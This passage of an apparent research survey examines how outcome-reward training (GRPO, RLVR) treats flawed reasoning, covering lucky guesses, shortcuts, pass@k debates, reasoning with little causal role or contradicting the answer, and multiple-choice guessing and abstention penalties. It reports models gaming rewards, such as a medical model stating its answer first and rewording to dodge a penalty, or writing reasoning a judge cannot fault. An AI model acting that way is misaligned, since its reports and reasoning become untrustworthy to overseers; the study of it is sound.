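The pressure disappears when every rollout for a question is right. In Wen and colleagues' training run, a noticeable share of the right answers to such questions still had flawed reasoning.

### When sound reasoning is rare

If the success rates stay at 0.9 and 0.25 but only 2% of rollouts are sound, flawed rollouts make up 93% of the right answers. The theorem still gives the expected signs, but flawed reasoning averages only −0.03, so training barely discourages it. Sound reasoning averages +1.45, but this helps little because the model rarely produces it. About 85% of groups of eight contain no sound rollout.

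Many of those groups still change the model. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give a formula for the chance that a group produces an update without containing any member of a rare set of correct rollouts. Applied to sound right answers in this example, it gives the following:

| Group size | Chance of an update with no sound right answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 36% |
| 8 | 78% |
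| 32 | 56% |
| 128 | 10% |

Medium-sized groups, which most training uses, are the worst. In a group of two, both attempts often get the same reward and so produce no update, while a group of 128 usually contains a sound solution.

If every flawed rollout has the same chance of success, a group with no sound rollouts adds only noise. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) points out that rewards don't directly change the probability of a rollout outside the group. That probability changes only as a side effect of updates to the rollouts in the group.

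An experiment in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. The researchers trained models on records of games where a rule sometimes changes, so switching tools after two failures may be the better bet. Outcome rewards moved the models toward the best decisions when the records showed the switch often enough. When the researchers made the switch rare in the records, the same training did worse than no training at all.

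Ren and colleagues suggest a related reason why models take shortcuts on very hard questions. If a model can't derive the answer, guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up. They haven't tested this conjecture in training.

### Competition among flawed methods

Training can reward a particular flawed method even when flawed reasoning is penalized on average. A method's average advantage is its success rate minus the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose 20% of rollouts reason soundly and succeed 90% of the time, 70% guess blindly among four options, and 10% eliminate two wrong options before guessing, which succeeds half the time. The mean reward is 0.405. Flawed rollouts as a group have an average advantage of −0.25, which is negative as the theorem requires, but those that use elimination average +0.19. Elimination has a positive average advantage as long as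 the overall success rate is below 50%.

It can even crowd out sound reasoning for a while. Rad and colleagues model GRPO as natural selection among methods. Each method has a score that determines its share of the rollouts, and training changes the score by the method's share times its average advantage. Their equation gives this result for a model that rarely reasons soundly:

| Method | Share of rollouts | Success rate | Average advantage | Next change in share |
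|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 2% | 0.9 | +0.93 | Falls slightly |
| Elimination | 70% | 0.5 | +0.12 | Rises |
| Blind guessing | 28% | 0.25 | −0.38 | Falls |

Sound reasoning has by far the highest advantage, but its share still falls. Its large advantage applies to 2% of rollouts, while elimination's small one applies to 70%, so elimination's score rises more than four times as fast. This contradicts the last step of the theorem, which infers a rising share from a positive average advantage. That inference holds with only two methods but can fail with three. In this model, sound reasoning starts to recover once blind guessing has nearly disappeared, provided that some rollouts still use sound reasoning by then.

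Rad and colleagues also consider the case where several methods all give the right answer every time. The method that is most common at the start eventually takes over. So a shortcut that never fails on the training questions can replace a sound derivation just by being more common at the start.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and rollout length, GRPO and two of its variants probably concentrate on a single strategy for each question, and the proof doesn't require that strategy to be sound.

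### Shared parameters

A real network produces every rollout with the same parameters rather than storing a separate score for each method, so updating them on one rollout changes the probability of others. Huang and colleagues measure this effect with the product of the gradients from two rollouts. If the product is positive, rewarding one rollout also makes the other more likely. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the product was much more positive for pairs of correct solutions that used the same method than for pairs that used different methods, where it was close to zero or negative.

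That somewhat supports treating a method as a unit that rises or falls together. But the groups were solution methods, such as different ways to solve the same equation, rather than sound and flawed reasoning. A sound solution and a flawed one may use the same method and share most of their steps.

Penalties can therefore discourage good reasoning. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied a single GRPO update to several small models for one question at a time, measured how the probability of that question's right rollouts changed, and reset the model before the next question. For some questions, the right rollouts became barely more likely, or even less likely. Removing the penalties on wrong rollouts often made the gains several times larger. The wrong rollouts in the affected groups tended to be nearly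 correct, or to have the right answer in the wrong format, so penalizing them also penalized good steps.

Removing all penalties lowered one model's average score by 1.3%, so it isn't a solution. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds the same problem in models that use tools. The problem gets worse when wrong rollouts closely resemble right ones, and when the model had assigned the wrong ones a low probability.

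The theorem describes how credit is distributed on average, but only experiments can show how the network responds to that credit. So none of this means that shared parameters usually work against sound reasoning.

### Luck and reliability

Averaging over many attempts works against lucky guesses because it reveals their low success rate. Wen and colleagues' argument answers the worry about chance well if the model also produces sound solutions often enough for training to find them.

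Reliable shortcuts and recalled answers keep succeeding on the same question, so averaging over attempts doesn't expose them. They can fail on altered questions, which the theorem doesn't cover. Wen and colleagues say the theorem explains what training optimizes but doesn't guarantee that the improvement will generalize.

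## What answer-only training does to reasoning

Several teams have checked the reasoning of models trained on outcome rewards, and their results seem to conflict at first. Wen and colleagues found many more sound solutions after training. Other teams found that the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning barely changed, or that the written reasoning often had little to do with the answer. The debate grew out of the broader question of whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new.

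### The dispute over pass@k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models, the versions that reinforcement learning started from. They used pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of $k$ rollouts has the right final answer. With $k = 1$ this is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$ it shows which questions a model can answer at all, however rarely. If $c$ of $n$ sampled rollouts are right, the estimate for one question is the chance that a random $k$ of them include a right one:

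$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

On every mathematics benchmark, the trained model did better with one attempt, but the base model overtook it as the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$. In one training run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model find its existing solutions more often and lose some of the rarer ones.

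*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that this limit arises because every rollout fails on the questions just beyond the model's reach, where new ways of reasoning would help most.

But guessing also raises pass@k. A program that picked random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would do surprisingly well on the AIME:

| Attempts per question | Expected pass@k |
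|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 64 | 6.2% |
| 256 | 22.6% |
| 1,024 | 64.1% |

Yue and colleagues knew about this problem, so they read solutions to the hardest questions themselves. They took questions that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and counted those with at least one right answer backed by sound reasoning:

| Questions | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
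| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

So the base model wasn't merely guessing on these questions. The check is small, though, and most of it covers grade-school problems.

### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues responded with verified pass@k, in which $c$ in the formula becomes the number of rollouts with both a right answer and reasoning that a judge finds sound. They tested DAPO-Qwen-32B, which its developers had trained from Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. An eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each solution several times.

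The base model caught up with the trained one on plain pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had reported, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on verified pass@k. Its lead held at every $k$ up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, whose questions came out after the base model's training data ended, so the base model couldn't have memorized the answers.

The advantage was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, whose easier competition problems the base model could already solve with sound reasoning in a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between Minerva's physics problems and the training data, which is plausible but doesn't explain the 9-point deficit that Yue and colleagues found on the same benchmark.

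The result also depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues read solutions to questions where the model had a few right answers and the judge had rejected all of them, and they agreed with those rejections. That is weaker evidence about the solutions the judge accepted. A judge that occasionally passes bad reasoning would raise the base model's score at high $k$, because only one of its many lucky answers has to pass. A judge that is easier to fool with the trained model's style would favor the trained model instead. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge can't find an error.

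Programming avoids most of this difficulty because a guess rarely passes a full set of tests, but the teams disagree there too. Yue and colleagues found that base models again caught up at large $k$. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the model it was trained from on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, and found a clear gain on most of them up to $k = 1{,}024$. A second trained model differed from its starting point at large $k$ only on the medium and hard problems. Lucky reasoning can't explain this disagreement, which probably has more to do with the choice of training recipe and test problems.

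A small study by Bangera and Gupta (2026), *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, adds a case where plain pass@k didn't fall. They followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256, measured on 128 questions, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of three questions.

Bangera and Gupta also planted arithmetic errors in the model's solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activity. For one type of error, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 checkpoints, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that training didn't change how the model represents such errors. The result is weak evidence about reasoning quality, because the model improved only slightly and nobody checked how often its own solutions were sound.

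Even after training, luck can account for much of plain pass@k. Mang and colleagues trained their four-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge at test time. On the AIME 2024, the model's verified pass@1,024 was 26.7%. Its plain pass@1,024 was 31.2 points higher, at about 58%, which is less than guessing whole numbers at random would be expected to score. Verified pass@k leveled off at around 64 attempts, so further sampling mostly added right answers with bad reasoning.

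Gemini rejects some sound solutions, so the true verified figure may be somewhat higher. Mang and colleagues compared this model with one trained on rubrics, rather than with its own base model. The gap they found therefore shows how much luck remained after training, but not whether training increased or reduced it.

### The flawed share during training

A model passes a question on the verified measure if at least one of its 1,024 solutions is sound. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a typical right answer can be trusted. That depends on the share of right answers reached through flawed reasoning.

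Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problem set and used Qwen3-32B to judge its reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of correct answers had flawed reasoning throughout training.

This is compatible with large growth in sound reasoning. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, and 30% of right answers are flawed at both points:

| Out of 100 rollouts | Early | Late |
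|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 14 | 42 |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | 6 | 18 |
| Wrong answer | 80 | 40 |

Sound solutions triple, and the theorem does predict an increase. Right answers with flawed reasoning also triple, so someone who reads only right answers will find the same share of sound reasoning as before.

Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, which took 32 processors more than two weeks, and reached about 44% accuracy, while the original developers had reported over 50%. Among correct answers, the average share with sound reasoning rose throughout training, both on questions the base model could sometimes answer and on those it had failed in all 64 attempts. This share rose slowly, and accuracy improved faster. After 400 steps, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time, but for the median question only about 70% of those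 correct answers had sound reasoning.

Both runs therefore ended with roughly 30% of right answers flawed, and the disagreement is about whether the share had fallen on the way. The models and judges differed, which may be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that the mix of questions changed. As a model improves, more of its right answers come from hard questions, where flaws are more common. For example:

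| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers from easy questions | 80% | 60% |
| Flawed share on easy questions | 25% | 20% |
| Flawed share on hard questions | 50% | 45% |
| Flawed share overall | 30% | 30% |

Wen and colleagues tracked easy and hard questions separately and found that the share with sound reasoning rose on both, even though the overall share didn't change. Ding and colleagues report only the overall share, so their flat rate could hide a similar improvement.

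On some questions, training may not improve the model's reasoning at all. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examines hard questions that a model fails to learn even when it sometimes answers them correctly. GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning behind the correct answers during training, and the scores on these questions did not improve. The paper attributes the correct answers to shortcuts that don't generalize.

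The flaws can also change in severity while their rate stays flat. Wen and colleagues tested this indirectly by fine-tuning fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate rollouts from different stages of training, then measuring the copies' accuracy on the AIME. Rollouts from later stages produced more accurate copies, and a copy trained on rollouts from the fully trained model matched that model's accuracy. The pattern generally held even for rollouts that the judge had rejected, so a flawed late rollout probably contains more useful reasoning than a flawed early one. However, the test still measures right answers, so a shortcut that works on AIME questions would also pass it.

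### Flawed solutions as stepping stones

If 30% of the rewarded solutions are flawed, withholding their reward seems likely to help. Ding and colleagues tested this in a second run, using Qwen3-32B to look for flawed positives and treating those it flagged as wrong answers. At first the model improved more slowly than usual, but it later overtook the ordinary run on AIME 2024.

Ding and colleagues conclude that rewarding flawed positives (correct answers reached through flawed reasoning) helps early in training, when the model can't yet produce many fully correct solutions, because it still moves the model toward the right answer. Later, the same reward holds the model back by continuing to reinforce unreliable habits it no longer needs.

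The arithmetic of GRPO shows how both effects can occur. Take an early group of eight rollouts with one right answer, reached by flawed reasoning. Under the ordinary reward, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. If the software counts it as wrong, all eight rollouts have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Now take a later group with four sound solutions, two flawed positives and two wrong answers:

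| Later group of eight | Ordinary reward | Flawed positives count as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each sound solution | +0.58 | +1.00 |
| Each flawed positive | +0.58 | −1.00 |
| Each wrong answer | −1.73 | −1.00 |

The stricter reward now separates sound solutions from flawed ones, and there are enough sound solutions to learn from.

The early update is useful if the flawed solution has only a small gap, but it teaches the model little if the answer was a blind guess. Ding and colleagues didn't separate these cases, so the slow start may come partly from having fewer usable groups and partly from losing helpful examples. The judge also makes mistakes, and a sound solution is penalized each time the judge wrongly flags it as flawed.

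They also found that flawed positives are most common on questions the model seldom answers correctly, which they treat as an early stage of learning. This evidence is weaker than the phrase "early learning stages" suggests, because it compares hard and easy questions at one moment and doesn't follow any question over time. In the actual training run, the overall share of flawed positives stayed flat.

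### Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer

All of these measurements assess whether the written steps are valid, but a model can also write steps that play no part in producing its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026, ICML) introduced two measures to detect such steps.

The first, causal importance, tests how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and make the model answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability it gives to its original answer at that point, and $p_T$ the probability after the full reasoning. The score is the average difference between the two:

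$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. If the model gives its answer a 90% probability from the start, the score is zero. If the probability stays at 10% until the last few tokens and then jumps to 90%, the score is about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

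Their other measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the text and ask GPT-4o-mini to recover it, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning passes if both attempts give the same answer.

Training Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles, improved its accuracy but reduced causal importance on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning short made almost no difference to the answer. On a task that involves rotating and cropping grids of numbers, for instance, the model got more answers right while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan without the intermediate grids. But on geometry problems, it calculated slopes and intersections and then used them.

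To see whether reasoning helped the model answer, Yu and colleagues also trained it to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the model did about 5 points better on average without reasoning. On tasks where either score was high, it did about 18 points better when trained with reasoning.

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. The starting point mattered as well, since tasks with low scores before training usually kept them. (Showing the model a few worked solutions beforehand, or adding a reward for either measure, raised the scores.)

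The theorem explains these results. If the text has no influence on the answer, sound text and flawed text are followed by right answers equally often. Then $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, and outcome rewards don't favor sound reasoning over flawed reasoning, so the text can drift while accuracy improves.

Low scores don't always mean bad reasoning, though. A model that settles on its answer in the first fifth of its reasoning and spends the rest checking it will lose most of its causal importance score. A correct solution that refers to "the grid above" without copying it out may fail the sufficiency test. The models were also small, and most of the affected tasks were outside mathematics, so we can't infer from the results how often the reasoning in competition-level math solutions has no effect on the answer.

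### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

Sometimes a model's final answer visibly contradicts its reasoning. In an example from *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026), a model that answers questions about images reaches $X = -11$ in its reasoning but gives 10 as its final answer. If 10 is in the answer key, the rollout gets the full reward.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with outcome rewards and tested it on 2,500 questions, 500 from each of five benchmarks. A judge model extracted the conclusion the reasoning supported and compared it with the final answer.

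| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 49.0% | 53.6% |
| Right answers with consistent reasoning | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| Right answers with inconsistent reasoning | 1.7% | 6.2% |

The number of right answers whose reasoning didn't support them rose by nearly as much as the total number of right answers. Their share of all right answers grew from about 3.5% to 11.6%. Counting only right answers with consistent reasoning, accuracy rose on three of the five benchmarks and fell on the other two.

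Accuracy with consistent reasoning reached about 51% after 20 to 30 training steps, then fell to 47% by step 140. A study that stopped at step 30 would have found a clear improvement in reasoning. The share of all answers, right or wrong, that had inconsistent reasoning rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. A three-billion-parameter version of the model started with a higher rate of right answers with inconsistent reasoning than the larger version, and this rate rose in both during training.

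This test is easy to pass, because even a guess counts as consistent if the text agrees with it. The rise in contradictions is therefore troubling, but the remaining 47% of solutions aren't necessarily sound.

### Why the results can all hold

A rollout can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a model remembers an answer and then writes out a textbook derivation, its reasoning is valid and consistent but has almost no causal importance. When the model simplified 16/64 by crossing out the sixes, that step produced the answer and was consistent with it, but was invalid. So the increase in sound solutions that Wen and colleagues found doesn't conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding of reasoning that had little causal importance.

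The difference between tasks may matter even more. Few models can answer a hard AIME question reliably without writing out the steps, so better steps bring more reward. On many puzzles and image questions, a model can reach the answer directly, so the reward depends little on the written reasoning. If this is right, outcome rewards should improve written reasoning most on tasks where the model needs it. The comparison with models trained to answer directly supports this on ReasoningGym, but none of these teams measured validity, causal importance and consistency in the same training run.

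## Guessing on multiple-choice questions

A model that guesses randomly on a multiple-choice question with four options will be right a quarter of the time, whereas a model that can't solve a competition problem will rarely guess the right number. Developers still train on multiple-choice questions because a program can grade them instantly and because they are plentiful in subjects such as medicine and law, where few other questions have answers that a program can check.

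In Wen and colleagues' theorem, β is the chance that flawed reasoning leads to the right answer. Multiple-choice questions raise β by an amount that depends on the wrong options.

### A formula for lucky choices

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, split this chance into two parts. (They are a different team from the Guo and colleagues who built MathOlympiadEval.) For a question with $n$ options, the formula is

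$$\beta = (1-\lambda)s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here λ is the weight of blind guessing, which succeeds one time in $n$. The rest of the time, the model leans toward some option despite its flawed reasoning, and $s$ is the chance that it leans toward the right one. Weak distractors make $s$ high because the model can dismiss them without solving the problem. If blind guessing has a weight of 0.5, the formula gives:

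| Options | $s$ | Chance of a right choice after flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.425 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

Going from four options to ten only slightly lowers the chance that bad reasoning gets the right answer, because it affects only blind guesses. Better distractors nearly halve that chance without adding any options. A question with two options and a tempting distractor is as hard to get right by bad reasoning as one with ten options and weak distractors.

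In the earlier example with a hundred rollouts, using better distractors to lower β from 0.425 to 0.225 would change the average advantage of a flawed rollout from −0.19 to −0.28, so training would discourage flawed reasoning about 50% more strongly.

In practice, $s$ and $n$ aren't independent. Nine distractors are more likely than three to include a tempting one, so adding options may also lower $s$.

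### Changing the number of options

Guo and colleagues started with ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They removed distractors at random to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. Then they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on about 8,000 questions in each format, and tested every trained model on all five formats. The extremes looked like this:

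| Accuracy | Llama, 2-option test | Llama, 10-option test | Qwen, 2-option test | Qwen, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2 options | 80.3% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| Trained on 10 options | 77.0% | 58.6% | 68.7% | 50.1% |

Models generally did best when the test questions had about as many options as the training questions. Part of the reason is a bias toward the letters used in training, which is unrelated to reasoning. After training on two-option questions, both models chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, even though the researchers had spread the correct answers evenly over all ten letters.

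The number of answer options in the training questions mattered much less when scores were averaged over the five test formats. Llama scored 63.1% after training on two options and between 65.5% and 66.1% after training on four or more. Qwen scored 58.9% after training on two and 58.8% after training on ten.

The number of options had a large effect on lucky rewards. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged a sample of responses from Llama and Qwen, and people checked its judgments. Right answers with flawed reasoning made up 24.1% of responses with two options and 9.5% with ten. Eliminating more than half of the lucky rewards gained Llama less than three points on average and Qwen nothing. These small gains are surprising, but they fit the theorem, since blind guesses between two options are also wrong half the time.

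### Weak and strong distractors

In another experiment, every training question had two options, and only the choice of distractor varied. Guo and colleagues measured a distractor's strength by having a model answer each question eight times and counting what share of its wrong answers chose that distractor. They then tested the trained models on ten-option questions:

| Distractor kept for training | Llama | Qwen |
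|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the model in training | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest for the model in training | 53.2% | 47.0% |

The weakest distractors clearly hurt results, but the strongest were barely better than random ones, so avoiding very weak distractors seems more important than finding the strongest. A distractor's strength also depends on the model. Training Llama and Qwen with distractors that were strong for DeepSeek-V3.1 worked slightly worse than training them with random ones.

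With the weakest distractors, the models may have learned less because the training became too easy, rather than because it rewarded bad reasoning. They soon answered many questions correctly in all eight attempts, and those questions then produced no updates. Their responses also got shorter.

Guo and colleagues used these results to design Iterative Distractor Curation. A language model writes new distractors, and the model being trained answers the question. The method keeps a new distractor if the model chooses it at least once. Once every slot holds such a distractor, the method tries to replace the weakest with a stronger one. The process runs for seven rounds and takes about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for training.

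A very tempting distractor can turn out to be correct. In a sample of 5,000 medical questions, 4.4% had at least one proposed distractor that meant the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". A separate check removes these distractors so that training doesn't penalize correct answers.

The team trained on MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, and averaged accuracy over five medical benchmarks. They also tried three ways of turning the questions into open-ended ones:

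| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original options | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options deleted | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Options deleted, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Curated distractors | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The paper's headline gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points from curation are relative to the untrained models. Compared with training on the original options, curation added 1.73 points for Qwen and 2.45 for Llama. Guo and colleagues repeated the runs with three random seeds to show that the gains are stable. However, the scores they list there for training on the original options nearly match the untrained models' scores in the main results, so it's unclear from these repeats whether the smaller gains would hold up.

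In a further test with only about 100 law questions, curation beat ordinary training by 2.7 points over three runs. The evidence that curation reduces lucky rewards is more direct, since right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 26.0% to 11.0% of the responses the team checked.

### What developers saw, and what they did about it

*Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt at Microsoft Research to teach a model medical reasoning using only multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO. At first the model analyzed the options, but later it began its reasoning with a sentence like "The correct answer is C" and then explained the choice. When the researchers penalized this, the model switched to other wordings that gave the answer away early. It eventually returned to more ordinary reasoning, but still gave the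 answer early in some examples.

An explanation that comes after the answer can't have helped to produce it. Zhang and colleagues hadn't seen reports of this shortcut in mathematics or programming, so they suspect that having the candidate answers in the prompt makes it possible. On MedQA, the model still matched one trained to give answers directly, and it beat that model by about eight points on health questions from MMLU-Pro.

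Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained Gazal-R1, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, using only multiple-choice questions in the GRPO stage. They report that the model could reach the correct letter through completely illogical or factually wrong reasoning. They didn't measure how often this happened and cite other groups' studies for the scale of the problem. The model's accuracy on MedQA was 86.9% before GRPO and 87.1% after.

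Other developers avoided multiple-choice questions. According to Guo and colleagues, the teams that built the large reasoning models Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either discarded them or made them open-ended. Nemotron-CrossThink, another training project, converted only the questions that made sense without their answer options.

Many multiple-choice questions don't work as open questions. "Which of the following is a fruit?" has far too many right answers once the list is gone, although "What is the most likely diagnosis?" still works. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) also excludes questions that ask which statement is false and questions with options such as "all of the above". Dropping such questions shrinks the training set and changes its mix of topics, while rewriting them risks changing their meaning.

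Free-form answers are also harder to grade than letter choices, which a program can match perfectly, because a correct answer may look nothing like the reference answer. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) includes a case in which a simple verifier rejected a complicated formula, while a slower verifier that reasons before judging accepted it as equivalent to the reference answer.

Rewriting the questions also removes the distractors, which experts often design around common misconceptions. In the medical experiment, the three kinds of conversion scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher than the original options for Llama, but the same or slightly lower for Qwen. These gains are modest given that conversion removes nearly all the benefit of blind guessing.

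### Answering from the options alone

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve language models the answer options without the questions for 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks. Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions that usually have four options.

In one case, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. The hidden question was which item would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, so the choice was right. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model got it wrong.

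But most strategies were less crude than this. The models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements, or worked out what the question must have been. On ARC, when a model guessed the question and then chose the right answer, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer. Some of these matches may come from memory, because the researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen the benchmarks in training.

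A model may have a high $s$ because it knows enough biology to reject three options, rather than because it uses superficial cues. That knowledge is real, but it isn't the reasoning that the question was meant to require.

Reasoning before answering significantly improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw only the options, and in at least 25 of 36 when they also saw the question. In a small training test, Balepur and colleagues found that GRPO improved a three-billion-parameter Qwen model more on full questions than on options alone. This suggests that training on multiple choice doesn't mainly teach models to exploit the options, although results from one small model are weak evidence.

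### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model should never abstain when a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. Any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Even a random date would have an expected score of about 1/365, compared with 0 for abstaining.

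"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that grading rewards guessing, and it focuses mainly on benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for abstaining. The argument applies equally to an outcome reward that treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

To make abstaining worthwhile, they propose taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected score is

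$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A blind guess among $n$ options has $p = 1/n$, so setting $t = 1/n$ makes the penalty $1/(n-1)$. With four options the penalty is a third of a point, and one lucky guess cancels out three unlucky ones. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) uses the same break-even point, with 3 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

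The penalty cancels only the expected gain from blind guessing. A model that eliminates two of the four options and then guesses still averages a third of a point. A full-point penalty would reduce that average to zero, but the model should then also abstain whenever sound reasoning leaves it less than 50% sure of an answer.

Stating the rule in the prompt may not be enough either. Wu and colleagues told six models from 2024 that a right answer or a refusal would score zero and a wrong answer would lose a point. The models should have refused every time, but on difficult science questions they refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers presented the same odds as a simple gamble, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could work out the odds, but often didn't while also answering a question. These models are now old, and nobody had trained them on such penalties.

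### Why the penalty cancels out in GRPO

Adding this penalty to an ordinary GRPO run changes nothing if every rollout is either right or wrong. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns $-c$ instead of 0. The new reward is

$$r' = (1+c)\,r - c$$

Subtracting the group's mean removes the $-c$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor $1+c$. In a group of eight with one right answer, the advantages are +2.65 for the right answer and −0.38 for each wrong one, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is zero, a third of a point or a hundred points. In variants that don't divide by the standard deviation, the penalty multiplies every advantage by $1+c$, which works much like a higher learning rate.

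The cancellation requires exactly two reward values. Zhang and colleagues found that penalizing wrong answers slightly reduced accuracy and made the model reveal its answer early more often. This is consistent with the algebra because they used PPO and had a separate penalty of −1 for badly formatted output.

The penalty starts to matter when abstaining becomes a third outcome with its own reward. Take a group of eight with one right answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, and an abstention earns 0:

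| Advantage of each rollout | No penalty | Wrong answer costs 1/3 | Wrong answer costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +2.65 | +2.46 | +1.98 |
| Abstention | −0.38 | +0.10 | +0.54 |
| Wrong answer | −0.38 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages abstaining exactly as much as answering wrongly. With the penalty, abstaining becomes more likely in this group. A lucky guess is still reinforced the most, so the penalty discourages guessing only on average.

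### Training models to abstain

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested this with GRPO on factual questions, most of them without answer options. One version of the reward gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". The other gave 0 for abstaining. Llama-3.1-8B, with access to retrieved documents, had these results on CRAG, the benchmark whose training questions they used:

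| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstaining counts as wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-way reward halved the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Accuracy can fall much further when a model knows little. For a Qwen model answering without documents, right answers averaged 28.6% over four benchmarks under the two-way reward and 18.6% under the three-way reward, while wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 12.9%. Some of the lost right answers were probably guesses, but the study doesn't show how many.

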